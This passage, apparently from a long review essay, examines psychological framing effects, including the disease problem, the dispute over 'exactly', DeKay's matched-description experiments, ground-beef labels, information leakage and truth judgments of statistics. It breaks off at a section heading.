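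Still, a forecast that "half" will "likely" survive is vaguer than the wording of the 1981 disease problem, which refers to "exact scientific estimates". The lower-bound account could help explain why the 1980 version, which lacked that phrase, produced a larger gap.

Even if people read the numbers as minimums, they may be wrong to. *Rationalising Framing Effects* (Fisher, 2020) makes this point by separating how people understand an option from how they evaluate it. Preferring "at least 200 saved" to a gamble that saves 200 on average is sensible, but this justifies the choice only if "200" meant "at least 200". Linguists disagree about this. Some hold that numbers mean "at least" by default and that context can narrow them to exact values, while others think that numbers are ambiguous or don't specify whether they are exact or minimums.

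Context matters on any of these views, and here it gives reasons both for and against an exact reading. A speaker who knew that 250 people would live would normally say 250, and the phrase "exact scientific estimates" encourages an exact reading. But these are still estimates, and the gamble describes what happens to everybody while the sure option doesn't, which might suggest that the fate of the remaining people is unknown. If the exact reading is right, participants who choose differently in the two frames have still made a mistake, but about what a sentence means.

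### The dispute over "exactly"

If the two wordings lead to different choices because people read "200" as "at least 200", then changing the wording to "exactly 200 people will be saved" should remove the framing effect.

Mandel added "exactly" to the options in two experiments in the 2014 paper and found no significant framing effect with that wording in either. In the experiment closest to the original, each participant saw one frame, with about 38 people per group. With the usual wording, 58 percent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26 percent in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. When Mandel added "at least" to the options instead, the effect was large.

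These numbers are weak evidence. With 38 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 16-point gap is roughly −6 to 38 points, which includes both zero and the 32-point gap that Mandel found without "exactly". The drop from 32 to 16 points was not significant either (*p* = .293).

Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with "exactly" in the text, using about 98 people per group from the online labour market Mechanical Turk. They found a strong framing effect (*p* < .001), which they reported in *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been running the problem with "exactly" in class every year. Among 250 students over two years, 63 percent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25 percent in the loss frame. This 38-point gap is larger than the gap in most replications of the ordinary version.

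Mandel posted a reply the same month, now archived as *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference*. As Fisher summarises it, Mandel argued that the two sets of results did not differ significantly, even though one showed a significant framing effect and the other did not. The reply also pointed out that, oddly, participants in the new data had hardly distinguished "exactly" from "at least".

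The statistical point is correct, but it doesn't help the lower-bound account much. If the two experiments are compatible, the larger one deserves more weight, and it found an effect. The other point is that people who skim past the word "exactly" haven't really been tested on it. But if they respond the same way to "exactly 200" and "at least 200", it is hard to see how the difference in meaning could drive their choices.

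Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect also persisted with Mandel's "exactly" wording and extra instructions meant to make people read the numbers as exact. Together, these studies make it unlikely that the lower-bound reading explains most of the effect. They don't show that the two frames give people equal information, however, because "exactly 200 people will be saved" still doesn't mention the other 400.

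### Some against none

Two other theories focus on what the descriptions mention. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd applied to framing in 1991, people reduce numerical information to its gist, the simplest meaning that lets them decide. The simplest gist of a quantity is whether there is some or none.

In the gain frame, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". The options differ only in that the gamble might save no one, so people prefer the sure option. In the loss frame, the sure option becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". People now prefer the gamble because it offers the possibility that no one dies. The size of the numbers doesn't affect either preference.

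According to the explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015, people's choices depend on whether each option's description mentions good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. The gamble's description mentions both in either frame. In the gain frame, the sure option's description mentions only a good outcome, so people prefer it to the gamble. In the loss frame, it mentions only a bad outcome, so people prefer the gamble.

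To separate these theories from prospect theory, Kühberger and Tanner (2010) deleted parts of the gamble. One of their four environmental problems concerned a disease threatening 12 species of fish. In the gain frame, 4 species would survive for sure, or there was a 1/3 probability that all 12 would survive and a 2/3 probability that none would. One version of the experiment left out the gamble's zero outcome (none survive in the gain frame, none die in the loss frame). Another kept only that part of the gamble.

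Under prospect theory, an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so deleting it should not change people's choices. Under fuzzy-trace theory, deleting it removes the contrast between some and none, so people should have no preference in either frame. They would be choosing between "some survive" and "some survive" in the gain frame, and between "some die" and "some die" in the loss frame. The explicated valence account also predicts no framing effect, because without the zero outcome both options are purely good in the gain frame and purely bad in the loss frame.

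When only the zero part remains, fuzzy-trace theory predicts a larger effect than usual, because each choice is simply between some and none. Prospect theory also predicts a large effect. The valence account predicts an effect, but its original form doesn't clearly predict a larger one.

*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China, twice as many as the 558 Americans and Europeans in the original. The table shows the percentage who chose the gamble, first in the gain frame and then in the loss frame.

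| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30 and 61 | 44 and 65 |
| Zero part deleted | 52 and 48 | 57 and 54 |
| Only the zero part left | 23 and 78 | 31 and 76 |

The effect disappeared when the zero part was missing and roughly doubled when only the zero part was left. This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of prospect theory set out in the previous section. A defender could say that the theory doesn't specify what people infer when part of a gamble is missing. A reader told only that there is "a 1/3 probability that all 12 species will survive" may suppose that a few will survive otherwise. That would explain why the gamble became more popular in the gain frame, but it would also mean that people respond to gaps in the descriptions.

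Zhou and colleagues ran two further experiments with a problem about sick children. In one, they varied the probabilities, and the same pattern appeared each time. In the other, they changed the number of children at risk so that the gamble's expected value was about 20 percent lower than the sure option's, equal to it or 20 percent higher. When both parts of the gamble were described in the gain frame, 44, 49 and 50 percent of participants chose it, respectively. Overall, the expected value made no significant difference to their choices.

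They take this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, since people who think in terms of "some" and "none" will ignore such differences. The theory also holds that people turn to more precise information when the simplest gist doesn't separate the options, as is the case when the zero part is deleted. The results fit this less well, because with that part deleted, the share choosing the gamble in the gain frame only moved from 56 to 59 to 60 percent as the gamble's expected value rose.

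### Eighteen descriptions

The deletion experiments tested only a few of the possible descriptions. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, worked through all of them. Either option can mention its good part, its bad part or both:

| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option, good part | 200 people are saved | 200 people do not die |
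| Sure option, bad part | 400 people are not saved | 400 people die |
| Gamble, good part | 1/3 chance that 600 people are saved | 1/3 chance that no people die |
| Gamble, bad part | 2/3 chance that no people are saved | 2/3 chance that 600 people die |

This gives nine combinations in each frame, or 18 in total, and 81 ways to pair a gain version with a loss version. A pair is matched if both versions mention the same parts. The standard disease problem is only one of the 81 pairs, and it is mismatched because its sure options mention different parts.

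Earlier studies had suggested that matched pairs produce no effect, because the effect typically disappeared when both options were complete, as in Mandel's experiment. In *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, Dou and DeKay (2019) reanalyzed seven comparisons from earlier work and found only a small effect after allowing for the gist of the options, but they found a sizable effect in a new experiment.

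The 2024 paper tested 906 people online and 521 students. Their choices depended heavily on what the options mentioned, but the frame still had an effect. When both options were complete, the effect was about half its usual size. This result was surprising, but the comparison included only 59 online participants and 38 students. DeKay and Dou also always listed the sure option first, which can sometimes enlarge the effect.

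In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. The sample roughly matched the census on gender, race, region and income, but people with no education beyond high school made up only 20 percent of those recruited, compared with 39 percent of the population. Each participant saw one of the 18 combinations and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The two options appeared in random order. DeKay assigned far more people to the comparison of complete descriptions, which now had 477 participants.

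The next table shows the percentage of choices that went to the gamble. Each row is a matched pair, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Sure option mentions | Gamble mentions | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good part | Good part | 36.7 | 52.2 | 15.5 |
| Both | Good part | 43.9 | 64.2 | 20.3 |
| Bad part | Good part | 62.0 | 82.3 | 20.3 |
| Good part | Both | 23.8 | 25.5 | 1.7 |
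| Both | Both | 25.0 | 34.9 | 9.9 |
| Bad part | Both | 35.2 | 47.5 | 12.3 |
| Good part | Bad part | 11.3 | 20.7 | 9.4 |
| Both | Bad part | 17.9 | 28.3 | 10.4 |
| Bad part | Bad part | 20.9 | 29.6 | 8.7 |

The standard disease problem compares 23.8 percent in the gain column (good part, both) with 47.5 percent in the loss column (bad part, both). The 23.7-point gap corresponds to a *d* of about 0.59, almost exactly what the first Many Labs project found.

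Within a single frame, the choice of parts matters even more. In the gain frame, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11 to 62 percent, although every version was about saving people and had the same underlying outcomes. An experimenter who pairs the most extreme descriptions can therefore produce a large effect in either direction. Comparing 11.3 percent in the gain frame with 82.3 percent in the loss frame gives an effect of 71 points, while comparing 62.0 percent with 20.7 percent gives a reversed effect of 41 points.

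The matched pairs still show an effect, with all nine gaps in the usual direction and seven of them significant. With complete descriptions, the gap was 9.9 points and the odds ratio was 1.84 (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.53). DeKay's 1.84 is higher than the 1.61 calculated from the percentages alone because it comes from a model that allows for differences in how much people like to gamble. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios and with either option first.

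DeKay mentions differences in countries, scenarios and procedures as possible reasons why earlier researchers missed the effect, but also notes that their studies typically had fewer than 100 people seeing complete descriptions. The small samples alone could explain it. If the true shares are 25 and 35 percent, a study with 50 people per frame, each making one choice, will get a significant result only about one time in five, so most such studies would report that complete descriptions eliminate the framing effect.

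### Why an effect remains

None of the usual theories of incomplete descriptions predicts the 9.9-point gap. On the lower-bound account, "200 saved and 400 not saved" leaves nothing to infer. In fuzzy-trace theory, the complete options contain some contrasts that favour the sure option and others that favour the gamble, and these cancel out. In the explicated valence account, both options mention positive and negative outcomes.

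DeKay's solution starts from a scoring system for the valence account. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if only the bad part and 0 if both. The larger the gamble's score relative to the sure option's, the more people should choose the gamble. This simple version predicted most of the variation in the table, but people chose the gamble more often in the loss frame than the scores implied.

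"400 people will not be saved" gets the same negative score as a chance that "no one will be saved". Kühberger and Tanner had remarked that the sentence about 400 people sounds better, since it allows for some survivors. Likewise, "200 people will not die" is good news, but not as good as "no one will die". In the complete descriptions, phrases with "not" appear only in the sure option.

DeKay therefore moved the sure option's scores (*V*) with a scaling factor, *f*:

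gain frame: *fV* + (1 − *f*)

loss frame: *fV* − (1 − *f*)

With *f* = 1, nothing changes. The value that best fitted the data was 0.61, which gives the sure option these scores:

| Sure option mentions | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Good part | +1 | +0.23 |
| Both | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Bad part | −0.23 | −1 |

A complete gamble still scores 0 in both frames. A complete sure option is now slightly good in the gain frame, because "200 saved" counts for more than "400 not saved", and slightly bad in the loss frame, because "400 die" counts for more than "200 do not die". People should therefore lean towards the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, even though they have all the facts. In the model, this effect is 1 − *f*, or 39 percent of the standard one.

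The rescaled model accounted for the whole pattern, leaving no significant effect of the frame. None of the other versions that DeKay tested did this. The model was not planned in advance, and DeKay estimated *f* from the same choices the model was meant to explain, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the value of 0.61 also removed the leftover effect in the two samples from 2024, which were not used to choose it.

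The model lacks independent evidence that people hear the phrases this way. DeKay inferred the scores from choices and did not ask anyone how good or bad "400 people will not be saved" sounds. Asking people to rate each phrase would test this directly. Prospect theory could also account for some of the remainder if "saved" and "die" still move the reference point when the descriptions are complete, although it would not explain why the choice of parts matters so much.

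The lower-bound reading still can't be ruled out entirely. In Mandel's experiment, 24 percent of people reported it after reading a complete sure option, compared with 64 percent after an incomplete one. If only people who read the number as a lower bound showed a framing effect, completing the description should cut the effect to about three eighths of its size, which is close to what DeKay found. This comparison is crude because it combines different people and different problems, and the explanation is hard to reconcile with the strong effects found when the wording included "exactly".

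### How much of the effect is unequal information

DeKay's gap for complete descriptions was 9.9 points, compared with the standard gap of 23.7 points. The simplest estimate is therefore that about 42 percent of the effect remains when people have the same information in both frames.

Another estimate comes from the nine matched pairs. Moving from the standard gain version to the standard loss version changes both which half of the sure option people read about and the language, from saving to dying. If the half changes first, the share choosing the gamble rises from 23.8 to 35.2 percent, and changing the language then raises it to 47.5 percent. If the language changes first, the share rises only to 25.5 percent, and changing the half adds the other 22 points. Averaged over the two orders, the missing information accounts for about 17 points, which leaves about 7 points, or about 30 percent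 of the effect, for the language.

Unequal information therefore seems to account for about 60 to 70 percent of the standard effect. People who respond to it may be reacting to a real difference between the two texts, even if they could have worked out the missing information by subtraction. The other 30 to 40 percent, or roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, is a better measure of how far people violate description invariance in this problem. It is much smaller than the 50-point effect that made the problem famous, and a researcher needs several hundred participants to detect it reliably.

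## Attribute framing: beef described by its lean or its fat

The disease problem is hard to interpret because people compare two options, and the descriptions of those options can leave out different things. Attribute framing experiments are simpler because people judge a single item, such as a pack of meat or a medicine, after reading one figure about it. Those who read the positive figure, such as the percentage of the meat that is lean rather than the percentage that is fat, usually give higher ratings.

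Even these two labels may not be exactly equivalent. If readers take the numbers as lower bounds, "75% lean" means at least 75 percent lean and "25% fat" means at least 25 percent fat, so the first beef could be leaner than the second.

### The 1988 experiment

Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, asked consumers to rate the taste, greasiness, quality and leanness of the same ground beef, labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated the beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean". Abrams (2017), in *Loss Aversion and Regulatory Focus Effects*, writes that the consumers judged it better tasting and less greasy with that label.

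Some of the consumers also tasted the beef, half of them before learning the label and half after. The label made less difference to people who had tasted the meat, and it did not matter whether they learned it before or after tasting.

The study was probably small. Coglode's *Framing*, a marketing guide and not a strong source, reports 96 participants and a seven-point scale. If the participants were split evenly across two labels and three conditions (no tasting, label first, tasting first), each group had 16 people. An estimate of *d* from two groups of that size has a margin of error of about ±0.7, so the finding that tasting weakens the effect needs support from other studies.

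Kühberger cites a 2023 paper by Poor and Isaac, who found that the framing effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. In an earlier taste test, Braun, Gaeth and Levin (*Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, 1997) gave people chocolate in a realistic package marked "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". Only the women showed a framing effect, and fat content mattered more to them than to the men. This suggests that a label has little effect on people who don't care about the property it describes, though a difference between subgroups is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned conditions.

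### Why tasting weakens the effect

Levin and Gaeth explained their result with an averaging model, in which a judgment is the weighted average of everything a person knows about the item. For the beef, this could be written as:

rating = (*w*₀*P* + *w*₁*L* + *w*₂*T*) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂)

Here *P* is the person's prior opinion of ground beef, *L* is the impression from the label, and *T* is the impression from tasting. The weights show how much each one counts.

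Suppose the lean label is worth 6 points and the fat label 3, and that the label and the prior opinion each have a weight of 1. Without tasting, the label makes up half of the total weight, so the two groups differ by 1.5 points. If tasting has a weight of 2, the label makes up only a quarter, and the difference falls to 0.75. The taste is the same for both groups, so it shrinks the difference only by reducing the label's share of the total weight. If people added their impressions instead of averaging them, tasting would not change the difference.

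The model also fits the finding about timing, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its parts. If the label changed how the meat tasted, people who read it before tasting should have shown a larger effect. But the groups were so small that Levin and Gaeth could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Associations, not gambles

The averaging model takes the label's impression as given. According to Kühberger, most researchers explain that impression by association. "Lean" brings favourable things to mind and "fat" unfavourable ones, and people's ratings reflect those thoughts. People do report more favourable associations with buying ground beef when it is described by its percentage of lean rather than fat, which is direct evidence for the first step.

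Prospect theory can't explain this effect the way it explains the disease problem, because someone rating beef isn't choosing between options or weighing probabilities. If we stretch the theory by treating lean as a gain and fat as a loss, it predicts the right direction, but so does any theory in which good words produce better ratings than bad words.

Loss aversion would more specifically predict that "25% fat" lowers ratings by more than "75% lean" raises them. Testing that would require a third group with a neutral label. *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* acknowledges the difference from the disease problem by adopting a more general definition of framing than earlier work in the tradition of Kahneman and Tversky.

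The associative account has its own weakness, which is that it says little about how large the effect should be.

### How large is the effect?

Attribute framing does not appear to have been tested in a multi-laboratory replication comparable to the Many Labs test of the disease problem. The evidence comes from single studies and meta-analyses of published work, which may overstate the effect.

Kühberger (2023) knew of no meta-analysis that gave an overall picture of attribute framing. However, Freling, Vincent and Henard had pooled 107 published articles in *When not to accentuate the positive* (2014), mainly to learn when the effect is strongest. According to construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Freling and colleagues found that framing had the strongest effect when the abstractness of the wording matched the reader's distance from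 the event, and a follow-up experiment supported this.

A smaller pool of 30 estimates, published between 1997 and 2003, gives an average *d* of 0.26, compared with 0.44 for risky-choice framing over the same period. The estimates range from −0.60 to 2.03, and about a quarter are negative, so attribute framing effects vary more than the beef example suggests.

#### Food

*The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food* (Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 25 articles. On average, people responded more favourably to the positive wording. The effect was larger for attitudes towards the food than for intentions, where it was close to zero and not significant. In a regression that allowed for other differences between the studies, the positive wording raised attitudes by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale and left intentions almost unchanged (−0.01).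 The dataset's 76 entries are group averages, half from positive wordings and half from negative ones, so they correspond to about 38 comparisons.

We can learn little from the average about labels like those on the beef, because only five of the 25 articles compared lean, non-fat or fat-free wording with fat. Many of the others compared the advantages of a food with its disadvantages, or the benefits of nanotechnology with its risks. Those pairs are not equivalent, because you can't work out the risks of nanotechnology from its benefits. Dolgopolova and colleagues also estimated that 98.2 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

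They suggest that attitudes are easier to change than intentions because intentions also depend on things such as social norms and how much control people feel they have. That is plausible, but the two sets of studies differed in other ways. Three quarters of the attitude results concerned a specific product, compared with 28 percent of the intention results. A quarter of the attitude results came from studies with labels, and none of the intention results did. Levin and Gaeth also cite a 1985 experiment in which people thought they were more likely to buy ground beef when they read its percentage of lean rather than fat, so equivalent wordings can affect intentions too.

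Dolgopolova and colleagues also conclude that labels influence attitudes more than advertisements and longer texts do, but their regression doesn't show this. It predicts each group's average rating, which was about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale in studies that used labels. That figure combines the positive and negative wordings. To find out whether labels strengthen the framing effect, they needed to test whether the difference in ratings between the two wordings was larger with a label.

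#### Medicines

Some recent effects are much larger. Spotts, Clemens and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes*, reported two preregistered experiments on allergy medicines. In the first, 375 Americans read about either a well-known brand or an invented generic. They read either that the medicine reduced symptoms for 74 percent of people or that 26 percent experienced no reduction, then rated it on 10-point scales. The values of *d* in the last column are calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

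| Rating | "74% reduced" | "26% no reduction" | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, generic | 8.01 | 5.82 | 1.46 |
| Attitude, brand | 8.26 | 6.38 | 1.28 |
| Effectiveness, generic | 6.98 | 4.31 | 1.53 |
| Effectiveness, brand | 7.34 | 5.18 | 1.10 |

Spotts and colleagues expected the wording to matter more for generics, because people know less about them. The gaps are slightly larger for the generic, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The size of the gaps stands out because the researchers had planned their sample assuming an effect equivalent to a *d* of about 0.34, based on an earlier review.

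These numbers are hard to interpret because of how the study checked comprehension. The researchers asked what percentage of people had *reduced* symptoms after taking the medicine, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched the percentage the participant had read. Taken literally, this rule required people who had read the negative wording to answer 26 percent, although the true answer was 74. About 93 percent of them passed. If the question had this form, most of the negative group thought the medicine helped only about a quarter of patients, and their low ratings came from a misreading. The researchers may instead have adapted the question for each group and described it loosely. Until that is clear, a *d* above 1 is not a safe estimate of how wording affects people who understand the figure.

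#### Choices between drugs

Large effects also appear when people choose between options instead of rating them. In an experiment in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people read a replication rate worded positively or negatively, then chose between two drugs, Ansulfazor and Trocamazor. The table shows the percentage who chose Trocamazor.

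| Replication rate | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 62 | 54 |
| 43% | 80 | 43 |
| 81% | 90 | 49 |
| 92% | 93 | 42 |

The difference was significant at every rate except 8 percent. A higher replication rate made the drug more popular with the positive wording, as it should, but made no consistent difference with the negative wording, where the drug was less popular at 92 percent than at 8 percent. People seem to have reacted to the mention of failed replications without much regard for how many there were. Writing the rate as a frequency, such as 4 of 10, didn't remove the difference between wordings, since 82 percent chose Trocamazor with the positive wording and 36 percent with the negative.

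#### Inequality

The results are less consistent when neither wording is clearly the positive one. For example, a writer can say that the poor have less than the rich or that the rich have more than the poor. Malapally, Methner and colleagues (2025), in *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, reviewed 71 experiments with pairs of this kind. The experiments had 20,063 participants, not counting those in two large experiments run on Facebook. The review included only studies that gave both groups equivalent information.

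The review found no general advantage for either wording. In some experiments, describing a disadvantage made discrimination easier to recognise and increased sympathy for the disadvantaged group. In others, describing an advantage made members of the advantaged group express less racism and support redistribution more. Researchers had measured many of the outcomes only once, and some manipulations differed in ways that could have biased the results.

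Unlike the beef labels, which name the positive or negative share of one property, these pairs change which group the sentence is about. They show how much the usual prediction depends on one word being obviously good and the other obviously bad.

### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory, introduced in 2007, describes in more detail what happens between reading a description and making a choice. It holds that people ask themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about an option and then what is bad about it, and that recalling answers to the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second. If wording affects which question comes first, it affects which reasons people have in mind when they decide. Somebody might start with the reasons to buy the beef after reading "75% lean", but with the reasons not to buy it after reading "25% fat".

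Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, pooled 27 papers to test the theory. Wording affected the order of people's reasons (*d* = 0.34), and the order and content of those reasons partly accounted for the effect of wording on choice. When experimenters manipulated the order, that effect fell from *d* = 0.92 to 0.39.

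The third result is the most persuasive because it comes from changing the order of reasons rather than only observing it. A drop of more than half is hard to explain if that order has no influence. However, asking people to begin with the reasons for an option may also hint that they should choose it, which could account for some of the drop.

The first result suggests a limit on how much the order of reasons can explain. If wording shifts that order by 0.34 standard deviations, even a perfect link between order and choice would shift choices by only about 0.34, well short of 0.92. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of studies and a written list of reasons is an imperfect record of what people thought. Still, experimenters can probably change the order much more than a label does, so the drop they produce may overstate the role order normally plays.

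Composto and colleagues pooled risky choices, choices between sooner and later rewards, and choices between options with several attributes. In all of these, people chose between options, while the consumers in the beef study rated one product. None of the numbers above therefore measures attribute framing as defined here, and the *d* of 0.92 is not evidence about beef labels, though query theory might well apply to them.

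### What a choice of words reveals

The accounts so far focus on how the label affects the reader, whereas the information leakage account starts with the person who chose it. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two wordings information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

Logically equivalent wordings can fail this test. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by McKenzie and Nelson that used a four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water. People were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had started out full, and "half full" if it had started out empty. A listener can therefore infer something about the cup's history from the phrase, even though both phrases describe the same amount of water.

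*On glasses half full or half empty* traces such inferences to what a phrase implies by default about the normal state of affairs, and to where the phrase directs attention.

A choice of words can also reveal an opinion. In a 1989 study by Duchon and colleagues, participants gave a research team a larger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead had participants describe the team's record to a manager, after telling them that the team was either impressive or unimpressive. They were more likely to mention successes when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team, beyond the number itself.

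An invented example shows how much a listener could learn from the wording. Suppose that half of all ground beef is leaner than average, and that speakers describe 80 percent of the leaner beef and 40 percent of the fattier beef by its lean share, and the rest by its fat share. A listener who hears "lean" should put the chance that the beef is leaner than average at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent. A listener who hears "fat" should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent. Both listeners know the exact fat content, but most shoppers don't know how it compares with other beef, and the wording gives them evidence about that.

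People do seem to draw this inference. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants how lean some beef was compared with other ground beef on the market. Participants rated it leaner when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat".

The account also explains why tasting weakens the effect. Someone who has tasted the beef has direct evidence about it and relies less on the speaker's hint. A rational listener combining several uncertain signals will often take a weighted average, as Levin and Gaeth's model does, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be to tell people how lean ordinary beef is. If the wording affects them only through what it implies about how this beef compares with ordinary beef, the effect should disappear, whereas on the associative account it should mostly survive.

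### How far this makes the effect rational

*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim than the evidence supports. It goes further than Sher and McKenzie and treats framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that convey different information.

The experiments show that people respond in the right direction, but they don't establish whether people respond by the right amount. In the example above, the wording moves the probability from 25 to 67 percent. A listener whose estimate moved from 5 to 95 percent would be responding to real information but would still be badly wrong. To show that a framing effect is fully rational, researchers would need to know how often speakers use each wording in each situation, then compare the listener's response with the correct one.

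Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which seems to treat boys as the standard. Their results suggest that such inferences are crucial to the sentences' effect, but that people do not always accept what they infer.

The speaker's motives matter even more. Leong and Lim (2018) found that speakers in a cooperative setting chose informative wordings, but a seller has a different aim. If a shop describes all its beef by the lean share, the wording "75% lean" doesn't indicate how the beef compares with other beef, and the listener in the example should stay at 50 percent. Anyone who responds to the seller's label as they would to a friend's description makes a mistake, even though the same habit is useful among friends.

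Another reason the label is uninformative in the laboratory is that the experimenter assigned it at random. McKenzie and colleagues argue that responding to it does not make participants foolish. They borrow a distinction from the psychologist David Funder, who used "error" for a violation of a norm in an artificial task and "mistake" for a bad judgment in ordinary life. In one visual illusion, for example, two tabletops drawn with identical dimensions can look different because the visual system treats the drawing as a scene with depth. That is an error about the drawing, but the same process usually leads people to judge real tables correctly.

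Leakage also does not readily explain the disease problem, where McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established it. Each version of the problem describes both programmes by lives saved or both by lives lost, so a speaker's preference for one wording would have to reveal something that favours the sure option over the gamble, and it is not obvious what that could be.

#### What participants think

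McKenzie and colleagues also tested Kahneman's belief that people want to give the same answer to both versions. They gave participants arguments on both sides. In one experiment, a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80 percent of patients or as leaving 20 percent sick. Just over half of the participants thought being influenced by the doctor's wording was in the patient's interest. The arguments made no significant difference.

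In the beef experiment, 45 percent of participants gave different ratings to "85% lean" and "15% fat". The researchers then showed them the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15 percent of participants changed an answer. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to rate the two descriptions differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had done so gave an average of 6.4, and the rest gave 3.3. After they read arguments for both views, the averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4.

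So people do not generally regret the effect, and Kahneman's claim looks too strong. But their approval is weak evidence that the effect is rational. Most of the people who defended giving different answers had just done so themselves, and they may have wanted to look consistent. The average rating of 6.4 is also barely on the "reasonable" side of the scale.

### Bermúdez's defence

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on grounds that don't depend on what a speaker reveals. In one of his examples, from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon has to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can see the killing as following Artemis's will or as murdering his child. Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the act differently under the two descriptions, even while knowing that they describe the same act. When important values conflict,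 a person should be able to see the problem from each side, and may then respond differently to each description.

McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to the argument and connect it to their own view that people's values often don't rank every option. They distinguish two reasons for this, one of which is imprecision. Suppose a shopper thinks one point of quality is worth between two and three points of convenience. An item with 5 points on each is then better than one with 4 for quality and 6 for convenience. But if the second item had 7.5 for convenience, the shopper's values would not rank either item above the other, and either choice would be acceptable.

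The other reason is conflict. Their example is Sartre's student, who is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. He may have precise views about each duty and still have no principle for weighing one against the other. Bermúdez's argument is about cases like this.

Kühberger replies that the argument does not carry over easily to equivalence framing. It is hard to see what could justify preferring a project with a 70 percent chance of success to one with a 30 percent chance of failure. McKenzie and colleagues similarly argue that someone would have to show that each particular effect reflects the flexible thinking Bermúdez has in mind. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and does not use it to explain simple risky choices.

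The Agamemnon case is closer to emphasis framing, because each description raises a consideration that the other leaves out. Knowing that an act follows Artemis's will does not tell anyone that it kills a daughter. With the beef, readers can work out either percentage by subtracting the other from 100. Levin and Gaeth found that people rated the beef as tasting worse when it was labelled by its fat. This counts against the argument that the labels create a real conflict of values, with "lean" bringing health to mind and "fat" bringing flavour, because the fat label should then have improved the taste ratings.

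Choosing also differs from judging. When someone's values leave two options unranked, neither choice is wrong. But how greasy a piece of beef is, or how lean it is compared with other beef, does not depend on the rater's values. Two different ratings of the same beef can't both be correct, so conflicting values can't justify them. Information leakage might, but only if the speaker's choice of words was in fact a sign of how the beef compared with other beef.

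## Judging whether a statistic is true

Some framing experiments ask people whether a claim is true rather than what they prefer, much as a juror must judge forensic evidence. As with judging how greasy beef is, people's values can't justify answering differently when the same fact is framed another way. If 20 percent of marriages end in divorce within ten years, about 80 percent don't, so it is a mistake to believe one figure and reject the other.

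The first studies of truth judgments found that people were more likely to believe a statistic when it was worded negatively, even though a positive label usually makes people like a product more.

### Hilbig's experiments

In *Sad, thus true* (2009), the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig reported three experiments in which participants rated statistics as truer when they were worded negatively. Two of the experiments were online surveys and one was an ordinary questionnaire, according to *Sad But True*, a Pacific Standard article about the work. In one experiment, half the participants read that 80 percent of German marriages last ten years or longer, and the other half read that 20 percent of couples divorce within a decade. Participants rated truth on a four-point scale. Jaffé and Greifeneder (2019), in *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?*, put the effect at *d* = 0.60 to 0.82.

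The negative wording might help people recognise true statements, or just make them more inclined to say "true". Hilbig tested this in 2012 with a model that treats each answer as either knowledge or a guess, and concluded that the wording affects the guesses.

Suppose people know whether a statement is true 20 percent of the time and otherwise guess, saying "true" on 60 percent of guesses after a negative wording and 45 percent after a positive one. They would then accept 68 percent of true statements with the negative wording and 56 percent with the positive. For false statements, the figures would be 48 and 36 percent. The negative wording raises acceptance by 12 percentage points whether the statement is true or false. If it improved knowledge instead, people would accept more true statements and fewer false ones.

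### A replication with political statements

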